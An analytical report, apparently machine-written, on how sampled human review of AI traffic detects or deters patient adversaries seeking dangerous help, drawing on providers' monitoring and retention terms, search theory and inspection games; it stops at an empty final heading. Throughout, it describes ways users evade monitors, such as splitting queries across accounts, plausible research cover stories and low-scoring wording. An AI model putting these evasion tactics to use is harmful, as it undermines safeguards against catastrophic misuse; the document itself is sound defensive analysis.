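# How much sampled review deters a patient adversary seeking dangerous help from AI

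## What providers review and what a patient adversary wants

In sampled review, people read a small share of what users send to an AI model to find misuse that software has missed or cannot judge. Companies that sell access to large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, screen traffic automatically and pass some of it to human reviewers, but no person reads most of it. Providers can accept that for minor rule-breaking. A user who needs a lot of help with something dangerous, and has the time to ask for it in small pieces, is harder to deal with.

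### Queries, campaigns and uplift

A query is one request to a model together with its answer. A campaign is all the queries that one adversary makes towards a single harmful goal, and *k* is the number of harmful queries it needs. A harmless project can also be spread over many queries. Someone with no training who is building a wooden sailing boat might ask a chatbot three hundred questions over a year, such as which timber resists rot, how long epoxy takes to cure in a cold shed, why the third plank split, and how much lead the keel needs. No single answer is enough to build the boat, and a stranger who saw only the epoxy question could not tell whether the person was building a boat or a table.

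The chatbot helps the boat-builder only to the extent that it does better than books and friends would have. For an adversary, the equivalent gain is uplift, the increase in the chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the word slightly differently, for how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a more specific baseline for one tier of biological and chemical risk, asking what a model adds for a novice who already has every tool that was available in 2021.

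How many queries a dangerous project takes is uncertain, and the number matters because sampled review relies on repeated chances to catch the same person. In December 2023, two AI safety researchers, Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt, debated this kind of misuse in the comments under O'Gara's forum post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. Greenblatt assumed that a small group of non-experts planning a biological attack would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, so at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in biosecurity, also allowed that one to thirty very good answers might be enough. If the lower estimate is right, sampled review would offer few chances to catch the group.

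The number of queries also determines the harm per query (*h*), the part of a campaign's total expected harm (*H*) that one answered query contributes. For cybercrime, Greenblatt thought that a provider wanting to keep damages under $100 million might only need to keep harmful queries under 100,000, or $1,000 of damage per query. A biological campaign could cause a catastrophe with a few hundred queries.

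A patient adversary is one who accepts delay, extra cost and many small steps to escape detection. They want all *k* answers without any reviewer putting the pieces together, and can split the queries across accounts, spread them over months or disguise their purpose. Splitting queries across accounts works only to the extent that the provider lacks linkage, the ability to tell that several accounts belong to one campaign. An adversary can also avoid review entirely by running an open-source model, which they can do without any provider watching. Greenblatt conceded in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a longer version of the argument, that it does nothing about such models.

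### From the classifier to the sanction

Review starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones. Some of this kind of software acts while the user waits. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, can divert cyber, biology and chemistry queries to an older model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Many of those sessions are innocent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to let benign questions through. On a service with millions of users, even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless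 queries wrongly flagged) produces more flags than a review team can read.

Automated screening does not always cover all traffic either. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

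A person or an automated system then has to choose which queries human reviewers will read. The review rate (*r*) is the probability that a human reviewer reads a given query. Under random sampling, *r* is the same for every query, however the user words it, which makes the sample hard to game but very wasteful. If 100 queries in a million belong to harmful campaigns and reviewers read 1,000 at random, they will find an average of 0.1 harmful queries. Reviewers could instead read the 1,000 queries ranked most suspicious. If those include half of the harmful queries, reviewers will see 50. But *r* then depends on the wording, and an adversary whose queries score low faces a review rate close to zero.

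The companies nearly always describe review that is prompted by a flag. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, OpenAI specifies that its experts look only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Microsoft combines flags with sampling. Under the terms in its *Data privacy*, it may select "a sample" of a customer's prompts and answers, but only after its systems detect signs of abuse by that customer. AI models review the sample first, and people review it "as necessary". None of these descriptions includes human review of a purely random sample of all traffic, which is the simplest case to analyse.

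The reviewer must then recognise that the query is harmful. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, then dismiss it, treat it as a violation or escalate it for closer investigation. The recognition probability (*s*) is the probability that a reviewer who reads a harmful query sees that it is harmful. For the epoxy question, *s* would be tiny if the reviewer read it alone and much higher if the reviewer also saw the questions about the keel and the planks. The review rate and the recognition probability together determine the detection probability (*P*), the probability that a reviewer reads and recognises at least one query of a campaign before the campaign is complete.

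After detecting misuse, a provider can block the answer, ban the account or report the user to the authorities. OpenAI may also ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft is more lenient with its business customers. According to *Abuse monitoring*, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. That is reasonable when the customer's own users caused the problem, but a patient adversary can also learn from the warning that they were detected. Greenblatt's plan, by contrast, relied on users not finding out that they had failed to evade the monitors until they were banned.

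Filters can stop an answer before the user sees it, but the human review that the companies describe happens after the exchange. Anthropic listed "real-time classifier guards" separately from "offline monitoring" in its May 2025 report on safeguards and kept the same division in its February 2026 risk report. A reviewer who later reads a harmful exchange cannot take back the answer and can only stop the rest of the campaign, which is why the definition of *P* includes a deadline.

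### What retention terms put out of reach

Nobody can later review data that the provider has not kept. *Your data* and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) set out OpenAI's storage terms for its API, which businesses and developers use to connect their own software to a model. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's retention rules for its most capable models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative for business customers that Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

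| Terms | What the provider keeps | When its own staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default (OpenAI) | Logs that may include prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days | After a flag |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention (OpenAI) | No prompts or answers | Never, except images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| OpenAI API, "Private Retention" (OpenAI) | Encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
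| OpenAI API, "Safety Retention" (OpenAI) | Content that classifiers mark as a possible violation | After a flag |
| Microsoft, default (Microsoft) | Prompts and answers held for human review | After a flag, or as part of a suspicious pattern |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring (Microsoft) | Nothing for human review | Never; software may still check |
| Anthropic's most capable models, default (Anthropic) | Prompts and answers for 30 days | Through a controlled and logged route, for example after a flag |
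| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Monitoring data, which the customer can hold in its own cloud | Not required; flags go to the customer's staff |

Wherever the last column reads "never", *r* is zero by contract, regardless of how much the provider would spend on reviewers. An adversary cannot simply choose those terms. The Next Web explained in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that zero retention is an option for eligible API customers, and ordinary chatbot accounts do not get it. Vetting customers does not keep out every adversary, though, since Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials.

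Both companies changed their terms in 2026 because of campaigns. On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, on the ground that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August OpenAI gave much the same reason for Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across related interactions and staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, never the text. By November Anthropic had partly relaxed its requirement by offering eligible businesses temporary zero retention on its Fable models while they waited for the new safeguards, according to its *Covered Models* (2026). For business traffic, providers are therefore using software to check longer histories of requests while giving human reviewers less access.

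Thirty days is short compared with a year-long project. If a chat is flagged as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. An adversary whose chats the classifier never flags leaves no such record.

None of the three companies publishes a human review rate in these documents. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content", and Microsoft does not say how large its "sample" is. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic does disclose some sampling rates, but they are for automated monitors running on its own internal traffic. Any value of *r* for customers' queries is therefore an assumption.

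### Why people do not read everything

The 2023 exchange between O'Gara and Greenblatt is still a useful starting point for estimating the cost of human review, although its prices are out of date. O'Gara assumed that the average subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, made 300 queries a month and that a human monitor could read each one in 15 seconds. Reading every query would then take 1.25 hours per user per month, which would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, $12.50 at $10 and $18.75 at $15. O'Gara thought this was affordable in principle but expensive enough that many companies would refuse to pay it.

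If anything, the estimate is low. Fifteen seconds might be enough to review a short chat message, but not to read a conversation in context, as OpenAI now describes, let alone to review a long task that a model carries out by itself. A reviewer paid five dollars an hour is also unlikely to be able to recognise dangerous biology.

Greenblatt proposed that people read only the most suspicious 0.01% to 1% of queries, depending on the use. On O'Gara's assumptions, 1% means three queries per user per month, at a cost of 6 to 19 cents, and 0.01% means one query per user about every 33 months. For biology, Greenblatt also proposed that the provider remove the relevant material from its main model's training data and serve biologists through a separate, more closely watched model.

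O'Gara objected that the saving depends on the ranking, and that attacks on automatic detectors often succeed at least half the time. Greenblatt answered that the attackers in those experiments could probably practise against the detector, while a provider that combines several monitors and bans people without warning would give attackers no such practice. Greenblatt added that even a weak monitor has many chances to detect a long campaign. To check this, Greenblatt wanted biologists and language-model experts to play the adversary and see whether they could make about fifty varied queries without a very high probability of detection. O'Gara pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested such a defence. Providers have since built much of it, but they have not published their review rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the amount they read falls within Greenblatt's range.

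Cost and privacy are both obstacles to this kind of monitoring. Greenblatt thought privacy might rule it out on a general-purpose service, and the data retention terms that banks and hospitals have since obtained suggest that this concern was justified.

### Stopping a campaign and discouraging one

Interdiction stops a campaign that has begun, whether or not the adversary feared detection, while deterrence makes a campaign so unattractive that the adversary never begins it. A review team nobody has heard of can interdict if it reads the right queries soon enough, but it cannot deter, because deterrence depends on how likely the adversary thinks detection is and how much the sanction would hurt. A visit from the police is a serious sanction, but a ban matters little to someone who can open another account the same evening. Providers don't disclose their review rates, so a would-be adversary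 has to guess them and may guess too high.

Neither will work every time, so a provider has to choose a tolerated miss probability (*e*), the largest chance of an undetected campaign it will accept. The right figure depends on how many people are attempting one. Greenblatt worried that with more than 200 would-be attackers, one of them would succeed by luck. Greenblatt therefore suggested a tripwire: if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company should either shut down the service or pay for enough extra human review to make failure five times less likely.

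If a provider reads a fraction *r* of its traffic, how likely is it to detect a campaign of *k* queries in time? Would that likelihood, combined with the sanction for being caught, deter someone who is prepared to wait? Which queries should reviewers read if they can't read them all?

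## The chance of catching a campaign when only some queries are read

Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of a provider's queries (the review rate, *r* = 0.01) and recognise half of the harmful ones they read (the recognition probability, *s* = 0.5). The chance that they read and recognise any given harmful query is then *rs* = 0.005, or one in 200.

A campaign gets through only if all its queries do. If the fate of one query has no bearing on the fate of the next, the chances multiply. Two queries both get through with probability 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99%, and *k* queries with probability (1 − rs)^k. The detection probability is what remains:

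P = 1 − (1 − rs)^k

At the rates above, reviewers detect 39% of campaigns that need 100 queries, 78% of those that need 300 and 99.3% of those that need 1,000.

### Greenblatt's example

In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt imagined a service for biologists whose provider could afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. A catastrophic project needed 100 queries, and a competent adversary could word them so that each had a 5% chance of landing in that 0.1%. The chance that all 100 avoid review is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the provider catches the adversary 99.4% of the time.

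An adversary who gets 19 out of 20 harmful queries past the monitor is still almost always caught. Greenblatt made this point in reply to O'Gara's objection about unreliable detectors. O'Gara accepted that the monitors of 2023 could probably pick out 5% of harmful queries, but worried that later attacks might regularly evade detection more than 95% of the time. That worry is reasonable, because *P* falls to 63% if the monitor picks out 1% of the harmful queries, and to 9.5% if it does no better than random sampling and picks out 0.1%.

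Greenblatt also counts a query as caught once it reaches a human, which sets *s* to 1. If the human expert recognises only half of the harmful queries they read, *rs* falls to 2.5% and *P* to 92%. The share of campaigns that escape then rises about thirteenfold, from 0.6% to 8%.

The number of queries matters at least as much. If reviewers had a 5% chance of catching each query, they would catch 79% of thirty-query campaigns, 40% of ten-query campaigns and 5% of one-query campaigns.

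### How much review each length of campaign needs

If a provider will tolerate a probability *e* of missing a campaign, it needs (1 − rs)^k to be no more than *e*, so *rs* must be at least 1 − e^(1/k).

| Harmful queries needed (*k*) | *rs* for 95% detection | *rs* for 99% detection | *r* for 95% detection if *s* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | Impossible |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% | 19% |
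| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.60% |

For long campaigns, *rs* must be about 3/*k* for 95% detection and 4.6/*k* for 99%. Raising detection from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more review. Short campaigns are harder to catch. If an adversary needs only one answer and reviewers recognise half of what they read, reading every query would still catch only half of the adversaries.

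The last column also shows how good a ranking has to be. Random review would have to cover 5.9% of traffic to catch 95% of 100-query campaigns, far more than the 0.01% to 1% that Greenblatt thought affordable. To catch as many by reviewing only 0.1% of traffic, the ranking has to make a harmful query 59 times as likely as an average query to reach a human.

### How many answers the adversary gets first

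A detection at the hundredth query counts the same toward *P* as a detection at the first, but the difference could be large for the people the adversary wants to harm.

If a campaign runs until reviewers catch it, the first catch comes on average at query number 1/*rs*. At Greenblatt's 5%, that is the twentieth query, which the adversary has already had answered. Campaigns vary widely by chance. Reviewers catch half by the fourteenth query, but about one in ten gets past 45.

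A campaign that stops after *k* queries gets *P*/*rs* answers on average. A provider with just enough review to detect 95% of long campaigns will still answer about a third of their harmful queries on average, so it prevents about two-thirds of the expected harm if every answer contributes the same harm (*h*). But some answers may matter much more than others. An adversary might need expert help mainly with the first twenty questions and be able to finish the rest from textbooks. If reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each query, there is a 36% chance that they catch none of those twenty.

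Slow review also lowers the chance of detecting a campaign before it ends. Suppose the adversary can send another 80 queries while one waits for review. In a campaign of 100, only the first 20 can then lead to detection before the end, and *P* falls from 99.4% to 64%. Greenblatt suggested pausing any user who has many queries waiting for review. The provider could also refuse more queries than people can read, or pass them to a weaker model. In Greenblatt's illustration, people read the most suspicious 0.2% of queries and software refuses the most suspicious 2%. However, a refusal gives the adversary some information about what the monitor flags.

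If a campaign is detected only after the adversary has all the answers, a ban achieves very little, but a report to the police can still be useful because they may find the adversary before anything has been built.

### A formula from submarine hunting

American naval analysts worked out much the same mathematics during the Second World War while studying how to find enemy submarines with planes and ships. In *Search Theory* (1974), the physicist Philip Morse, who directed the group, dates its first technical report to May 1942. Richardson, in a chapter also called *Search Theory*, writes that the group had established many of the field's basic concepts by that spring. One of its members, the mathematician B. O. Koopman, brought the results together in 1946, including a formula for random search.

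Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, sets out Koopman's derivation. An aircraft flies a path of length *L* over an area *A* and spots a submarine whenever it passes within a distance *W*/2 on either side. Koopman cut the path into *n* short pieces. Each piece sweeps a strip of area *WL*/*n*, and if the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere, the strip contains it with probability *WL*/*nA*. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the aircraft misses on all of them with probability (1 − WL/nA)^n. As *n* grows, this approaches an exponential, and so

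P = 1 − exp(−WL/A)

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), written for rescue planners, calls *WL* the search effort and defines coverage as that effort divided by the area. A coverage of 1 means enough effort to sweep the whole area once, but a random path overlaps itself and misses some of the water, so the chance of detection is only 63%.

Each term has a counterpart in query review:

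| Search at sea | Review of queries |
|---|---|
| Area (*A*) | All traffic divided by the campaign's *k* queries |
| Length of path (*L*) | Number of queries that people read |
| Width of the swept strip (*W*) | Recognition probability (*s*) |
| Coverage (*WL*/*A*) | *krs*, the number of harmful queries that reviewers can expect to catch if they do not stop at the first |

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries in a month and 100 of them belong to one campaign, or one in every 100,000. Reviewers read 100,000 queries and recognise half of the harmful ones they read. The effort is then 50,000 and the coverage is 0.5, so Koopman's formula gives a 39% chance of detection. The exact formula also gives 39%, and the two agree closely as long as *rs* is small.

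Morse found the same curve in a task closer to reading queries, searching disordered shelves for one book. People scan between 100 and 200 books a minute and often stop to check the wrong title. These false alarms slow the search without changing the shape of the curve. At 150 books a minute, someone looking through 1,000 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one within six minutes and forty seconds. False flags should affect reviewers in a similar way, by taking up time they could have spent reading other queries.

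Orderly search detects more than random search for the same effort. At a coverage of 1, the Coast Guard's standard model gives a 79% chance of detection for visual search along evenly spaced parallel tracks, compared with 63% for a random path. Reviewers can also be orderly by always sampling at least a few queries from each user, as Greenblatt suggested. If an account's 100 queries are all harmful and reviewers recognise half of what they read, reading each query with a probability of 3% detects the campaign 78% of the time. Reading exactly three queries from every such account detects it 87.5% of the time for the same amount of work, because no account escapes by having none of its queries read.

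A pilot searching the sea can fly over the same water again, so the chance of detection in Koopman's formula approaches certainty as the effort grows. But reviewers have a limited number of queries to read. Once they have read them all, *r* is 1 and *P* stops rising at 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is 63% if *s* is 1% and the campaign has 100 queries. A second reading helps only if the second reader notices something that the first did not.

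Koopman also assumed that the target was equally likely to be anywhere. Shubert thought this reasonable for a searcher who knows nothing about the target's position. In query review, the assumption holds under random sampling but not when software ranks the queries, because an adversary will try to word theirs to rank low. As late as 1974, Morse described the theory of searching for an active evader as just beginning.

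In wartime service, radar planes hunting German submarines had an effective search width only a half to a third of what the manufacturer had claimed from laboratory measurements. Morse attributed this to worn equipment and tired operators, and advised planners to measure the width in conditions close to those of a real search. The finding applies to sampled review with little adjustment. If Greenblatt's 5% came from a laboratory test and the true figure were a third of that, *P* would be 81% instead of 99.4%. Later sections cover the measured performance of reviewers and monitors.

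### When the same disguise works every time

All of these results assume independence. Shubert called this assumption "the crucial one" in Koopman's derivation and showed that it cannot strictly hold. The limit requires the aircraft's positions to be independent even when they are only a moment apart, but an aircraft cannot jump from place to place. When Shubert modelled the aircraft as moving continuously and at random along a line, the chance of detection early in the search grew with the square root of the search time instead of in proportion to it.

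The provider can use a random number generator to select each query for review independently, but it can't make whether the reviewer recognizes a dangerous query independent from one query to the next. If an adversary poses as a vaccine researcher and the reviewer believes the story at the third query, the reviewer will probably believe it at the thirtieth.

Suppose that 30% of campaigns use a framing that reviewers never recognise. For those campaigns *s* is zero, so *P* cannot exceed 70% at any review rate. If reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each query in the other campaigns, they detect 69.6% of all campaigns of 100 queries. A provider that knew only the average catch rate, 3.5% per query, would use the formula and expect to detect 97%. Doubling its review would raise the expected figure to 99.9% but the actual figure only to 70.0%.

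The Coast Guard's manual gives a similar example in which rescuers search an area twice, but there is a 25% chance that the missing people are somewhere else. The two searches would find someone inside the area 88% of the time, but the overall chance of success is only 66%, and more searches there could not raise it above 75%. The manual advises planners who have searched thoroughly and found nothing to ask whether they are looking in the wrong place. Similarly, a provider that has read many queries and found no campaigns should ask whether its reviewers can recognise them. In the example above, nearly 99% of the campaigns that escape use the framing that reviewers cannot recognise.

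Total blindness is an extreme case, but any variation in *s* between campaigns also lowers *P*. Suppose that reviewers catch 9% of the queries in half of the campaigns and 1% in the other half. The average is still 5%, but *P* for 100 queries is 82%, not 99.4%. Reviewers would have caught nearly all of the careless adversaries at 5%, so the higher rate adds little, while the lower rate lets many more of the careful adversaries escape.

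The chance of a miss, (1 − rs)^k, is a convex function of *s* (its graph curves upwards) whenever *k* is at least 2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The true miss rate is therefore never lower than the rate computed from the average *s*, and it is higher whenever *s* varies between campaigns.

The loss can be severe for long campaigns, which would otherwise seem the easiest to catch. Suppose the chance of catching each query varies between campaigns, with every value from 0 to 10% equally likely. Reviewers then miss about 10% of campaigns of 100 queries and 1% of campaigns of 1,000. If the chance were 5% for every campaign, they would miss practically none of the 1,000-query campaigns. Longer campaigns are still easier to catch when the chance varies, but ten times as many queries reduce the misses only tenfold.

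Variation within a campaign has the opposite effect. If reviewers have a 10% chance of catching each query in one half of a campaign and no chance of catching those in the other half, they miss 0.5% of such campaigns, slightly fewer than the 0.6% they would miss with a 5% chance on every query. A few careless questions can expose an otherwise careful adversary, who therefore benefits from a disguise that holds up throughout.

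This is a good reason to use reviewers and monitors that make different mistakes. Greenblatt proposed combining monitors, some of which would see only the question or only the answer, and having the provider randomly leave out or paraphrase parts of the text. Greenblatt also suggested choosing some queries for human review uniformly at random. A random sample can reach campaigns that the ranking always puts near the bottom, but it cannot help if the disguise also fools the human reader.

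### Many adversaries

Even the favourable 99.4% chance of detection applies to only one campaign. If 200 adversaries each run an independent campaign with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all 200 are detected is 0.994^200, or about 30%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one adversary gets every answer it wanted, and the expected number that do is 1.2. An adversary that escapes detection might still fail in the laboratory, but review would not have stopped it.

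If the campaigns are not independent, the expected number is still 1.2, but the outcomes cluster. Adversaries who copied the same trick might all fail or all succeed.

If every campaign can be caught, a modest increase in review could be enough. Raising the catch rate from 5% to 7.9% per query would reduce the chance of any success among 200 campaigns of 100 queries each from 70% to 5%. But if just 1% of campaigns use a disguise that always works, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 gets through, however much the provider reads.

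Greenblatt designed the tripwire for large numbers of adversaries. In the example, once more than three investigations are open, the provider would raise the catch rate to about 6.5% per query, making each campaign five times less likely to succeed. The chance that at least one of 200 campaigns succeeds would then be 21%. That is still high, but the provider could tighten review again if more cases appeared.

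Whether the warning comes in time depends on what share of campaigns the reviewers can see. If adversaries arrive one after another and reviewers detect 99.4% of them, there is a 2.3% chance that at least one goes undetected before the fourth detection sets off the tripwire. If 30% of campaigns are invisible to reviewers, that chance rises to 77%. Greenblatt also expected the cases the provider caught to help it learn how well its safeguards had worked. Those cases could show how many harmful queries reviewers had missed before the first catch, but only for adversaries whose disguise eventually failed.

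## Inspection games and the review rate that makes a campaign not worth starting

The detection formula assumes that the adversary sends *k* queries whatever the provider does. But real adversaries can weigh the odds and decide not to start, and a provider that finds few campaigns can decide to review less. Game theorists have studied such contests, called inspection games, since the early 1960s, when the question was how to check that a country was keeping an arms-control treaty.

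### The game for two players

Suppose an adversary gains 2 from a campaign that works and loses 1 if the provider catches it. The provider loses 1 by reviewing, which always stops a campaign, while a missed campaign does harm of 10. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists the adversary's payoff first.

| | Provider reviews | Provider does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary runs the campaign | −1, −1 | 2, −10 |
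| Adversary stays away | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider always reviews, the adversary stays away, and the provider is paying for reviews that catch nothing. If the provider then stops reviewing, the adversary begins a campaign, and the provider wants to review again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing.

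If the provider reviews with probability *y*, the adversary's average payoff from a campaign is 2(1 − y) − y, or 2 − 3y. The payoff from staying away is 0, so the adversary is indifferent when *y* is 2/3. If the adversary runs the campaign with probability *x*, the provider loses 1 by reviewing and 10*x* on average by not reviewing. The provider is indifferent when *x* is 1/10.

The provider's review probability of 2/3 depends only on the adversary's gain and loss, and the adversary's campaign probability of 1/10 depends only on the provider's costs. If the punishment rises so that a caught adversary loses 8 instead of 1, the provider's review probability falls to 1/5, but the adversary still runs the campaign one time in ten. The harsher punishment saves the provider money on review and prevents no campaigns. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about criminal justice,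 as *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) recounts. Reducing campaigns in this game requires changing the provider's payoffs. Halving the cost of review, or doubling what the provider loses from a missed campaign, halves *x* to 1/20.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also give a solution for inspectors who sometimes miss violations. If an inspection finds a violator with probability λ, the violation earns *l*, the fine is *f* and an inspection costs *c*, the inspector inspects with probability l/(λ(l + f)) and the potential violator commits a violation with probability c/(λ(l + f)). An inspector who is half as likely to find a violator must inspect twice as often. Their inspector keeps the fine, so in their version a heavier fine reduces violations as well as inspections. An AI provider earns nothing when an adversary goes to prison, so Tsebelis's version fits better.

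The odd result also requires a provider that adjusts its review to the number of campaigns. A provider with a fixed budget does not, and there a harsher punishment works in the ordinary way. If the provider in the table always reviewed half the time, a campaign would be worth 0.5 to an adversary who stood to lose 1, and −3 to one who stood to lose 8. Providers see only the campaigns they catch, so they could hardly track the true number as closely as the equilibrium requires. (Experiments on whether people behave as these games predict come later.)

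### When a campaign is not worth starting

Let a successful campaign be worth *G* to the adversary, and let *L* be what they lose if the provider detects it. They succeed with probability 1 − P, so starting is worth (1 − P)G − PL on average. That is negative, and the adversary stays away, when

P > G/(G + L)

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1 the threshold is 2/3, the provider's review probability in the table.

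Substituting the formula for *P* into this condition shows how much review is needed to deter the adversary. The chance of getting through, (1 − rs)^k, must be less than L/(G + L), so *rs* must exceed 1 − (L/(G + L))^(1/k). When *rs* is small, this threshold is roughly ln(1 + G/L)/k.

| Loss if detected (*L*) | *P* must exceed | *rs* needed, 100 queries | *rs* needed, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
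| 10 times *G* | 9.1% | 0.10% | 0.95% |
| 4 times *G* | 20% | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Equal to *G* | 50% | 0.69% | 6.7% |
| A tenth of *G* | 91% | 2.4% | 21% |
| A hundredth of *G* | 99% | 4.5% | 37% |
| A five-thousandth of *G* | 99.98% | 8.2% | 57% |

Because of the logarithm, the review rate needed for deterrence rises slowly as the sanction weakens. For a 100-query campaign, cutting the adversary's potential loss from *G* to 1/5,000 of *G* raises the required rate only about twelvefold.

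A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter an adversary who thinks prison would be four times as bad as success would be good. To reach that chance over a campaign of 100 queries, with reviewers who recognise half of the harmful queries they read, the provider would have to read 0.45% of its traffic. That lies within the 0.01% to 1% that Greenblatt thought affordable, and the provider wouldn't need to rank the queries first. But the adversary loses *L* only if detection leads to prison. If one detection in ten ends in a conviction, the expected loss from detection falls to 0.4*G*, the chance of detection *P* must exceed 71%, and the provider has to read 2.5% of its traffic.

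Suppose an adversary values success at $100,000 and risks only an account that costs $20 to replace. Deterring them requires a detection probability of 99.98%. At Greenblatt's 5% chance of catching each query, *P* for 100 queries is 99.4%, which is too low. The remaining 0.6% chance of success is worth about $590 to this adversary and the expected loss is about $20, so they start the campaign. Review fails as deterrence here but works very well as interdiction, since the provider stops 994 out of every 1,000 such campaigns, provided that the people it bans do not come back under other names.

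The reverse can happen too. A provider that detects just over 20% of campaigns deters everyone who fears prison as much as the first adversary did, but anyone who starts anyway has an almost 80% chance of finishing. If the provider catches only a few campaigns, it can't tell from that number alone whether its review is deterring people or missing most campaigns.

The *P* in the condition is the adversary's own estimate, and *G* is only the advantage of the provider's model over their next best option. If an open-source model would help nearly as much, *G* is small and a little review is enough to deter them from using the provider's model, but this doesn't prevent much harm. The condition also gives a detected campaign no value to the adversary, although they keep any answers they received before the ban. If those answers are useful, deterrence needs a higher *P* than the table shows.

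### A few inspections over many periods

Campaigns and review both take place over time. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side can count the inspections as they happen. An inspector who uses too many early leaves the later periods unguarded, and one who saves them all leaves the early periods unguarded.

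The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector loses 1 if a violation goes uncaught and gains 1 if it is caught. The violator's payoffs are the opposite, and doing nothing gives both sides 0. Suppose the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability *x*. If the violator waits, then with probability *x* the inspection has been used and they can safely violate in the second period. Otherwise the inspection remains and they do nothing, so the inspector loses *x* on average. If the violator acts in the first period, the inspector's average payoff is *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1. The two payoffs are equal when −*x* = 2*x* − 1, so *x* is 1/3.

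The violator also strikes in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector catches them one time in nine, they succeed four times in nine, and nothing happens the other four times. The inspector loses 1/3 on average.

That loss arises only because the violator can see the inspection. If inspections were secret, the inspector could pick either period with equal probability, and a violator would face even odds in both and gain nothing on average. AI providers already have this advantage, since users cannot see whether anyone has read their queries.

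Dresher's violator acts once or at every opportunity. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, allows any number of violations with different rewards. In one example they are thefts of nuclear material, and the most valuable is the theft that completes a bomb. An uncaught violator keeps each reward and goes on, while a caught one pays a penalty of *b* times the reward at stake and the game ends. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability

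s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i)·b^(m − i) for every *i* from 0 to *m*, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. It does not depend on the recognition probability. The formula does not include the number of violations the other side intends or the rewards for them, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about earlier violations that went unseen. A provider that cannot tell how many harmful queries it has already answered is in the same position.

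If a caught violator only has to stop (*b* = 0), the formula reduces to m/n, and every set of *m* periods is equally likely to be inspected, which is simple random sampling. Within this game, then, a provider whose only sanction is to end the campaign can do no better than to sample at random. Even then, someone who violates at every opportunity succeeds (n − m)/(m + 1) times on average before the first catch, so 9 inspections in 100 periods allow an average of 9.1 successes.

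Penalties let the inspector save more inspections for later. With three inspections for thirty days, the chance of an inspection on the first day is 10% if there is no penalty and 6.4% if the penalty is ten times the reward.

von Stengel proves that, when the violator may act more than once, the inspector can ignore the violator's progress only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. A ban with no further penalty fits, because *b* is zero throughout. A prison sentence doesn't, since it is much the same whether the adversary was asking for the first answer or for the one that completes the project. The best review rate would then depend on how far the campaign had got, and the provider can't see that.

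It also matters whether being caught ends the game. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm that has a truckload of toxic waste to get rid of every day for twenty days. It can dump each load in the river or dispose of it legally for half the fine, and it carries on after being fined. The inspector can watch on only one day, and should choose the first with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game, which ends when the violator is caught, an inspector with one inspection in twenty periods uses it in the first with probability only 1/21 if the penalty equals the reward. An adversary who always returns after a ban is more like the firm.

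### Announcing a review rate and keeping to it

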